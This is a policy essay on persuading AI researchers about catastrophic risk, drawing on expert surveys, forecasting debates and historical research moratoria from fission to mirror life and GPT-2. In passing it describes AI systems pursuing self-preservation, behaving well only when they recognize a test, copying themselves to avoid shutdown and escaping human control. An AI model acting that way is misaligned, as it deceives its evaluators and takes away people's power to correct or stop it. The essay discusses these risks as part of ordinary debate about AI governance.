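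Baum recommended respected messengers, and AI safety researchers have often lacked them. Until recently, most academics thought the field "very fringe," David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of it to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Much of the field publishes on its own forums, and natural-language researchers complain that its newcomers rediscover existing methods. Hobbhahn, who admits that this happens, found that academics tended to ignore a blog post but would read a paper. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know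 how to write academic papers, or that they were too busy.

### Why many researchers remain unconvinced

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked AI researchers about specific objections. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and the 111 respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

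| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
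| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

At most ten safety researchers took part, so their averages are rough. Field sees two worldviews in the answers, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, but many respondents did not fit neatly into either. Since 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought people overstate those risks, at least a fifth must have thought both. These views are compatible, because a danger can deserve study even if the people who talk most about it exaggerate.

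Field suspects that unfamiliarity causes much of the skepticism. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The correlation may also arise because people who already worry about the risks read more about them.

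Reading a short text did little to close the gap. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four brief readings, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and, as a baseline, a news article that did not mention AGI. Concern rose slightly afterward, but the rise could have been due to chance. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per reading, so Field could have missed a modest effect.

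Many objections to the warnings deserve a serious answer. One is that companies will have to solve the problem in the ordinary course of business, because a model that ignores its users is a bad product and developers test their systems before releasing them. Several of Gates's interviewees made similar arguments and added that AI, like people, does not need to be perfectly aligned. In 2022 skeptics could point to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and ask why a larger version would not keep doing what users want. The usual reply is that customers notice only some failures. A sufficiently capable model might behave well because it recognizes a test, or produce work that nobody can check. So commercial pressure gives good reason to expect helpful models and less reason to expect safe ones, though the two sides dispute how much less.

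Other skeptics distrust arguments that extrapolate from trends. One of Field's respondents wrote that anyone who extrapolated Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, would eventually predict transistors too small to be physically possible. Researchers who have lived through several disappointments have good reason to discount the next forecast. But events have weakened the claim that advanced AI is too distant to matter. Kestin and Soares note that AI became able to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted. This does not prove that a more capable model would escape control, but the reassuring view depends on tests, off switches and institutions all working.

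Some researchers accept that AI is dangerous but worry more about what people will do with it. The academics Hobbhahn spoke to found it far more plausible that a government would use AI for surveillance than that AI would cause harm nobody intended. Respondents to Field's survey mentioned unethical corporations, fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. A researcher who fears misuse already has a reason to support limits on release or a delay, though campaigners often treat such answers as a failure to understand. Trying to change that person's mind about loss of control first may be wasted effort.

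### Longer debates

The Forecasting Research Institute gave skeptics eight weeks, since a reading or an hour's talk might not be enough to change their minds. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were not. The concerned participants were experts in the field. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Both groups read background material, debated online and by video call, and could summarize one another's arguments well by the end.

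In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Even these small changes were partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in an earlier tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially moved the other.

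The participants in the 2023 debate also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was a discovery by METR or a similar evaluator that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive, but they would respond to real demonstrations that confirmed them. Still, the institute expected that learning whether evaluators had made such a discovery would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. In its example, a skeptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and sees a one-in-five chance of some alarming finding would move to about 3.4 percent if the finding came and 0.4 percent if it did not.

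Someone may support caution without a high estimate of the risk. One skeptic called a 1 percent risk high, and another thought that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. The two groups also gave much closer estimates when asked about a broad set of severe harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 30 percent among the skeptics and 40 percent among the concerned. Campaigners could ask what a researcher would do given their current estimate of the risk, instead of trying to raise it.

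Few of these participants built AI systems for a living, so the debates are better evidence of how persistent the disagreement is than of how lab staff would respond. Both groups said they would learn a great deal from whether their peers changed their minds. Persuading one well-respected researcher may therefore influence more people than ten strangers making the same argument.

### Between agreement and stopping

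By 2025 many researchers close to the frontier already believed in at least one serious danger. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven current and four former research scientists at frontier labs. Twenty of the 25, including at least two of the current lab scientists, called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical about explosive growth than researchers at the labs, so the people nearest the work were, if anything, easier to convince that it could become dangerous.

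The study probably overrepresents people who had thought about the subject, since the researchers invited 182 people and recruited partly through personal connections. It still shows that belief can be far from a willingness to stop. Participants disagreed about whether "red lines," limits that should trigger a strong response when AI crosses them, were a good idea, but almost all favored measures to make the labs' work more transparent.

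Some people accept the danger but do not think their own project adds to it. Among Gates's interviewees, those who did not want to work on alignment often said that it was not their problem or that they were too far from the forefront. Many assumed that governments, companies or other researchers were dealing with it. A scientist who works on medical images can reasonably claim to be far from the problem, but someone who trains frontier models can't. But people worried about AI founded some of the leading labs, so employees there may believe that their project makes the world safer than it would otherwise be.

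Researchers also disagree about whether stopping would help. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they were divided over whether slower or faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In Field's survey, most safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon," while people in industry held more varied views. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers more narrowly about systems that would have experiences of their own. On average, they disagreed that developers should never build such systems (−0.70, where negative numbers mean disagreement) and that governments should ban them (−0.91), but agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now (0.79). Opinions about other kinds of AI may differ, but these answers fit the preference for transparency over red lines, and an argument that doesn't halt a project may still lead researchers to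 modify it.

Finally, changing course can hurt a researcher's career or income. An academic who abandons a productive topic may publish less, and when Hobbhahn was having his conversations, working on AI safety could hurt a career because it was not an established academic field. Lab employees can lose more. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, so a young researcher who left for a university would take a large pay cut. One resignation would hardly change the danger, and everyone would share that tiny benefit while the employee alone bore the loss, so even a convinced and fairly unselfish person has a reason to stay.

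Stopping a project can put a company's funding at risk. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that researchers may worry mainly about superintelligence, but the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Arguing about the danger doesn't remove that financial pressure. To get a company to stop or change a project, a campaigner has to reduce the money it would lose by stopping or ask for something it can afford.

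### The 2022 dispute over direct outreach

In 2022 a LessWrong user proposed a more direct approach, finding the leading researchers trying to build AGI and persuading them to stop. The user had already tried this in the chat forum of EleutherAI, an open-source AI group, and the conversation had gone reasonably well.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, warned that the strategy could easily backfire. If someone walks up to a researcher and accuses them of hastening the apocalypse, the researcher will tell them to go away. Worse, the researcher will think they have heard the argument and found it stupid, and will ignore a better version later. Byrnes recommended treating researchers as future allies and starting from what they already believe. A campaigner could be more direct with people who already accepted the danger, which might explain the good reception at EleutherAI. Another commenter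 doubted that people at DeepMind would respond as well to the same words.

One commenter had long opposed calling for bans because campaigners needed the industry's goodwill. Climate campaigners can appeal to climatologists, but most recognized AI experts work in the industry, as if petroleum engineers were the only authorities on the effects of fossil fuels. The commenter had since become less patient, partly because AGI seemed closer and winning over the industry would be of little use if the industry built AGI first.

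Others worried that the people most concerned about safety would be the ones to leave. If 30 members of a 100-person team are worried, and 20 of them resign along with two unworried colleagues, the worried share falls from 30 percent to 13 percent. The proposal's author replied that researchers' concern about safety matters little if their work speeds up the danger, and that many of those persuaded would keep their jobs out of inertia and could push for safeguards from inside. This is a good reason to ask some people to change their projects before asking them to resign.

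*Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, November 2022) argued that more alignment researchers should spend their time trying to slow AI down, including by talking to the researchers building it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that doing this on a large scale would probably be harmful. He had recently asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on AI alignment, and only two had given one he did not find clearly flawed. A common weakness was failing to explain why larger models would not behave as well as InstructGPT. Shah feared that wide outreach would produce "a mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" and useless solutions. He thought people in the labs' safety and governance teams were much better placed to do most of what the post proposed, because they knew the constraints and could discuss confidential work.

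Shah was the only judge in this test, and an argument that fails to satisfy an expert may still be right. One reader could not yet make a case that would convince Shah but expected to learn how in one to three months, and wondered whether the others had simply never worked on it. Another, who had run a similar test, found that people often misquoted the machine-learning literature or treated unusual results as settled, but still thought it useful for researchers to have a general sense that the risk was real. Shah's point about insiders is more convincing, although insiders also have a reason to please their employers. Transformer quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said the company held claims about how good AI would be to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

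John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a discussion with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the post. Wentworth compared outreach to selling software to hospitals. A sensible seller finds out who decides on purchases at each hospital and speaks to that person, instead of advertising to everyone who works in medicine. Wentworth argued that campaigners should likewise work out who effectively makes a given decision at a lab, such as whether to publish a result. These people may not have the most senior titles. Getting them to agree that AI is risky would not be enough, so campaigners should take them through the reasoning until they see why the decision is right.

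Larsen replied that nobody outside a lab can know in advance which decision will matter. He imagined an ordinary employee who notices during a training run that a model is rapidly becoming far more capable than people, stops the run and takes the evidence to the leadership. The employee would do this only if they already understood the danger. Wentworth agreed that talking to everyone was feasible in a company of about a hundred people, roughly the size Larsen had in mind for OpenAI. But he thought large organizations seldom become more sensible. Their staff follow what the organization rewards, so if a lab rewards teams for products that pass a safety test, the teams will learn to pass the test.

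Targeting senior people also has problems. They are hard to reach and used to strangers who want something from them, and a campaigner who has never spoken to an ordinary researcher may waste the one meeting they get. Still, Wentworth's approach suits requests to halt or delay a particular project, which need a decision from a few identifiable people, while Larsen's suits dangers that someone will first notice during hands-on work.

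No study has compared friendly with hostile outreach to AI researchers, or outreach by insiders with outreach by outsiders. Gates's interviews show only that long, well-informed private conversations can go well. Ninety-five percent of the interviewees responded when Gates contacted them again, so not many can have left deeply offended.

### When a warning advertises the technology

Some participants in the 2022 dispute thought that even the best argument about AI's dangers could encourage people to build it. To convince someone that AGI could overpower humanity, a campaigner has to argue that undiscovered methods could make AI vastly more capable across many fields. A listener may conclude that such methods exist and are worth looking for, and in research, learning that something is possible can be a large part of discovering it. The warning may also attract people who want power or who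 trust only themselves with it. Elon Musk, an early and prominent convert to the view that AI threatens humanity, later co-founded OpenAI.

The proposal's author answered that this hardly applies to people already trying to build AGI, since they know how powerful it might be. That answer has become stronger, because warning an OpenAI employee about automated AI research now reveals nothing new. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief scientist has publicly described a plan to build automated researchers that would improve AI further, a development that most of their interviewees listed among the gravest risks.

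Outside the labs, warnings about AI can still advertise it. Transformer accuses AI companies of using danger this way. Their leaders warn that powerful models could be catastrophic, then say they must build a safe version quickly, before someone worse builds a dangerous one. An investor or a government could accept the whole warning and decide to pay for a faster project. Campaigners can reduce this risk by explaining why the builder would not control the result, since a person who expects to lose control of a weapon has less reason to want it first. They can also leave out technical details that would help someone build the AI.

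## Agreements among scientists not to do certain work

If one scientist gives up a dangerous experiment, a rival may soon do it and publish the results. A professional norm reduces that risk because it applies to everyone in the field. It usually starts when a few respected insiders name a narrow line of research and explain publicly why nobody should pursue it. Colleagues sign the appeal, journals reject papers that violate it, and funders stop paying for the work. Anyone who goes ahead then risks losing publications, grants and the respect of their peers.

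That penalty comes too late to prevent the first violation. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, his university dismissed him and a court later sent him to prison, but the girls had already been born. So nearly everyone who could do the work has to accept the norm beforehand.

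### Szilard, Joliot and the secrecy of 1940

In the 1930s, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about nuclear chain reactions, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. These reactions can power a reactor or a bomb. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reports that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought his proposed reaction unworkable, disliked secrecy and, since he had patented his ideas, suspected that he wanted money.

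News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, and Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that a cable might follow asking physicists not to publish. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

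The plan gained support only after that. Fermi still thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia group's papers. On March 31 Szilard's circle cabled Paris with a detailed scheme. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Niels Bohr agreed, two prominent British physicists promised support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers.

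Joliot called the proposal reasonable but too late, because he had read that the American press had already announced the Washington group's result. Szilard explained that the group had found something different and harmless, but Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now."

Joliot's team later recalled several reasons for rejecting the pact. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The French thought a bomb was many years away and industrial nuclear power much closer, and they feared losing funding for nuclear power if others published first. They doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, or that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr would have made it more plausible.

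Publication of the Columbia papers had been delayed about three weeks. On April 22 the French group published an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission, which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

A similar plan succeeded in June 1940, as German troops overran France. Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to journal editors through one of its committees. The committee would review papers on fission, circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement.

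Earlier that year Fermi had angrily resisted withholding his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and was therefore suitable for a reactor. George Pegram, a senior colleague, finally persuaded him to withhold it. German physicists measured carbon's neutron absorption incorrectly, abandoned carbon, and never obtained enough of the rare material they chose instead.

Breit's plan protected the credit that scientists would otherwise have lost. Szilard had gone further and suggested paying young physicists extra, since they needed publications to make their names. But the main difference from 1939 was the war, which had led even some opponents of secrecy to support it. The agreement restricted only publication. American physicists continued the research and built the bomb, helped by knowledge that German physicists lacked.

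### Recombinant DNA, bird flu and a balloon in Sweden

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey tumor virus into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut, but postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria.

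Laboratories appear to have complied with the moratorium for about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced it with rules graded by risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would continue to defer the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these rules in June 1976.

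The Asilomar meeting, which people often cite as proof that scientists can govern themselves, was "incredibly messy and human," according to the historian Luis Campos, quoted in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and participants began setting guidelines only after lawyers at the meeting mentioned liability. The moratorium was easy to accept because it covered a few experiments, which most biologists expected to resume under safer conditions.

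In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka created forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the teams to leave important details out of their papers. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals.

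The pause lasted a year. The signatories wanted time to explain the work's benefits and let governments review the rules, but they never conceded that the work was too dangerous. Both papers appeared in 2012, and in January 2013 forty researchers announced that work could resume in countries that had settled their conditions for it. The US government later paused funding for a wider set of such experiments, which suggests that officials did not think the researchers had resolved the problem.

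Harvard's SCoPEx experiment ended without any agreement among scientists that it was unsafe. Its leaders wanted to study whether reflecting sunlight could cool the planet by releasing a small amount of mineral dust high in the atmosphere and measuring how it behaved. They planned a first balloon flight in northern Sweden in 2021 to test the equipment, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected to the whole project. Harvard's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the researchers had consulted the public in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

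The objectors had only one university to influence, and the flight needed a launch site in their region. They could not stop people who cared less about public approval. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American startup, launched balloons carrying sulfur dioxide in Mexico without waiting for any committee. The amount was tiny, but the launch went ahead after a more careful academic project had stopped.

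### Mirror life

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life consistently uses one form of DNA and one form of protein. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. It might help explain how life began or serve as a factory for long-lasting drugs. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, a biologist who attended, told Ornes. No immunologist or infectious disease specialist was at the meeting.

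That same year a foundation then called Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks. He came to fear that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants without their immune systems responding properly, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria could not control them. In February 2022 he explained his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman, hoping for the same, took the argument to leading ecologists and immunologists he knew, but none of them could reassure him.

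By late 2023 a growing group of scientists was trying to disprove the claim. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared an early grant to explore mirror-life technologies. Relman and a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy visited Glass and went through the arguments on both sides with him. Glass at first thought the danger could not be real, then started to feel ill as he realized where two decades of his work might lead.

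In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The 38 authors included researchers who had long hoped to make mirror bacteria, and most had initially doubted the risk. They rejected the compromise of building a bacterium that could not survive outside a laboratory, because someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. They asked funders to refuse such projects and recommended preventing anyone from producing a full set of mirror genes or proteins.

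But they proposed no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine, and said most work on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. Chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, so they were asking biologists to give up little of medical value.

In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) reported that a German government advisory committee had supported the main findings and that hundreds of scientists, ethicists and officials had backed the call for safeguards at meetings in California and Paris. They also wrote that they knew of nobody still trying to create mirror bacteria. Several American funders confirmed they would not pay for such work, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. By spring 2026, UNESCO had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

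Some scientists still think the alarm about mirror organisms is premature. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that any harm from them was "about position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he argued that they would compete poorly with natural bacteria. Others note that immune systems already recognize some sugars in both mirror-image forms. Nobody can test the worst predictions directly without making a mirror organism.

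Even researchers who accept the danger disagree about where to stop. Adamala favors drawing the line at mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would build mirror proteins, because the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China sees a large gap between a ribosome and a living cell, and wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry does. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists who help draw these lines may have an interest in protecting their own research.

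The norm has not yet been seriously tested, because nobody has had to abandon a nearly finished mirror bacterium. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that the first mirror organism is 10 to 30 years away, and Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that speeding up the work would cost $500 million to $1 billion. In March 2026, a United Nations scientific advisory board warned that progress on components could make the organism cheaper to build and let more people attempt it (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

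Still, the campaign changed the minds of people whose own research was at stake, which the outreach to AI researchers seldom did. The organizers spent nearly three years on it, relied on respected specialists and invited those specialists to prove them wrong. The circumstances were also unusually favorable, because a biologist could accept the whole argument and continue most of their work.

### GPT-2 and Connor Leahy

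In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. AI researchers had long shared their models freely, but OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce spam and fake news. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and published only a much smaller version. OpenAI called the decision an experiment because it expected the field to need publication norms eventually. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics, some of whom saw a bid for media attention.

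OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. It reported in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had published a full-size model. The AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases. A few labs were thus voluntarily following a norm.

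Soon afterward, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their own full-size copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, which they had just disproved. OpenAI released the original in November, nine months after the announcement. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). By 2024 anyone could train a similar model for about $20, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024).

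During those nine months Connor Leahy, a computer science student, publicly changed his mind about releasing a copy of the full model. He had trained it on computers that Google lent him for free, and had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. On June 6, 2019, he announced that he would release it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, and he explained his thinking at length. On June 13 he announced that he would not release it.

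*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post that shares its title with Leahy's announcement, reproduces much of his account. Three OpenAI employees talked with him for an hour. They were friendly, told him about dangers he had not known of and described more internal debate than he had expected, but he still leaned toward release. He then spoke with Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That conversation convinced Leahy that his decision mattered beyond GPT-2, because someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. He also believed that if colleagues punished those who delayed a release, everyone would cut corners to keep up.

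Leahy still stood by most of his original arguments about GPT-2 itself. He held back because he accepted a norm, which didn't require him to agree that this model was dangerous. Campaigners who can't settle a dispute about risk might get further by arguing for a norm.

With OpenAI's help, Leahy discovered during the same week that his copy was much worse than the original. It scored 109 on LAMBADA, a text-prediction test where lower scores are better, while GPT-2 scored 8.6. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) judged his copy no more dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had already published. He thought he knew how to fix it, and that even the weak copy might give someone a shortcut to a better one, but he was giving up far less than he had believed when he made his threat.

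One commenter on the LessWrong post called Leahy's decision not to release the model purely symbolic and thought he would have released it out of spite if people had insulted him. The post's author replied that Leahy had also answered plenty of snide comments, and that an hour of respectful attention from OpenAI had not been enough to change his plan. Both could be right, since courtesy may have kept him listening until he heard an argument that convinced him. Going public with the plan also helped, since Shlegeris later said he would not have talked to Leahy otherwise.

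Leahy was persuaded in 2019 to change his plans for one model, but he did not turn against open models in general and judged later ones separately. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, which trained and published open models resembling GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its own service. EleutherAI argued that outside researchers needed such models to study safety.

### Impact statements and closed models

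Conferences can also promote a norm, because researchers need them to build careers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement about its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist that included whether authors had discussed potential harms.

If a conference requires a statement about a paper's effects on society, the author writes it after finishing the research, when it is too late to choose a safer project. A few vague sentences can satisfy the requirement, and reviewers who know the mathematics may be unable to judge predictions about society. Writing the statement may still make a young researcher think about misuse before starting the next paper. The requirement has much less influence on a frontier lab, which can announce a model on its own website without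 submitting anything to a conference.

AI labs became more secretive. In 2023 OpenAI published almost no details of how it built GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered, because withholding the details also protected the company's trade secrets. That year Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone leaked them online within about a week. Other developers deliberately publish their models' weights. Keeping models closed became common among companies that profit from it, so it is weak evidence of a professional norm.

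### When such norms hold

Agreements among scientists not to do certain work seem more likely to succeed when few groups can do the work, everyone can tell what is off-limits, scientists give up little by stopping, and there is another way to get most of the benefits.

| Case | Groups able to do it | Boundary | Cost of stopping | Other ways to the benefits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Few, in several countries | Fairly clear | Credit and funding | Sharing manuscripts privately | Failed in about three weeks |
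| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Few, but increasing | Two named kinds of experiment | Some months' delay | Partial, through safer experiments | Held until rules replaced it |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | A few dozen flu researchers signed | Fairly clear | A year's delay | Disputed | Held for a year |
| SCoPEx, 2021 | One | One planned flight | Years of preparation | Partial, through models and laboratory work | Project ended |
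| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | None yet | Clear for the organism, disputed for components | Low so far | Mostly, through chemistry | Holding, but untested |
| Full-size GPT-2, 2019 | More than five | One size of model | Low | Partial, through smaller versions | Held for about six months |

Six cases chosen with hindsight cannot prove a rule. The recombinant DNA moratorium held even though the technique promised enormous benefits, but its participants expected a short delay, which people accept more readily than a permanent ban. The fission plan of 1939 involved few groups and had a fairly clear boundary around the work it covered, but it still failed, partly because Joliot expected to lose by it.

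Frontier AI meets the first condition better than critics often suppose, because only a small number of developers can train such models. But GPT-2 shows how quickly that number grows once a model is no longer at the frontier. As the cost of reaching a given level of capability fell, an agreement about that level would need to be renewed or enforced in some other way. A single holdout can also undo an agreement, as Brown's researchers did in 2019.

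Defining which work to rule out is a bigger problem. A bacterium either consists of mirror molecules or it doesn't, but AI models improve by degrees, and one training run can make a model better at both curing diseases and designing them. A lab could promise not to exceed a certain amount of computing power, but better methods would let it build a more capable model within that limit. A limit based on test results would correspond more closely to the danger, though developers can dispute the tests and may only learn the results after training the model.

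A frontier lab that stopped would also lose far more than the few hundred euros and some recognition that Leahy risked. Its leaders resemble Joliot, who feared that rivals would get the credit and the money for an industry he hoped to found.

Specialized systems can provide some of the benefits people want from AI, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, without a general model that might escape control. But they can't replace everything a general model does, and the labs' business plans depend on the work that only general models can do. For example, a narrower tool would not be an adequate substitute for a company that expects its models to do most kinds of office work.

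Another reason scientists have less power over AI companies is that frontier labs don't need journals or public grants. Breit could control publication because physicists needed journals, and the mirror-life group could ask public funders to refuse grants. Researchers at frontier labs do care what their peers think of them, but many of those peers work for the same company or one like it.

Norms against narrower practices are more likely to succeed. Researchers could refuse to train models specifically to design biological weapons, to let an AI system train its successor without human review, or to publish the parameters of a model that has failed agreed safety tests. Most labs would give up almost nothing by refusing the first. They would give up more each year by refusing the second, as AI does more of the research, so researchers would do better to ask for that norm early.

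## Grants, investment and founding a lab as ways to steer research

A frontier lab can do without journals and public grants, but it needs a lot of money, and people worried about AI have tried to steer research by supplying it. Some attached conditions to grants, others bought shares or a board seat, and a few started their own labs. How much funders could demand of a group depended mostly on how easily it could get the money elsewhere.

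### Conditions on a grant

In 2020 an AI institute at Stanford University began withholding grants until applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel considered harm to society. University ethics boards usually consider only harm to the people taking part in a study, so many of them decline to review AI research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that they tied the review to grants because researchers often seek funding, which gives a university leverage it rarely has.

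Applicants wrote a statement of at least a page about the risks their project posed to society and how the research design would reduce them. The institute first chose on merit the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two professors from different fields then read each one and scored their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. The panel recommended funding or sent the proposal back with questions, and the exchange continued until the applicants had an acceptable plan. It could also recommend rejection, but the institute made the final decision. Early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organizers began asking for specific countermeasures.

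The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent back all six of the large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, or 39 percent overall, and eventually supported every one. Of the 35 teams with small grants, 23 answered a survey, and 58 percent of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project. Because so few teams responded, the journal version of Bernstein, Levi and colleagues' *Ethics and Society Review* (2021) gives a plausible range of 37 to 77 percent for the true share. Among respondents whose proposals the panel had sent back, the figure was 67 percent. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the program because they liked the idea of the review.

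The changes were modest. A team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present, after the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. Another team was developing a way to sense stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The team described how it would protect the data and promised to explain the privacy features in every paper, and the panel accepted this. The review would have achieved very little for someone who thought nobody should build such a sensor. Still, unlike the NeurIPS impact statements, it came before the researchers had settled their methods.

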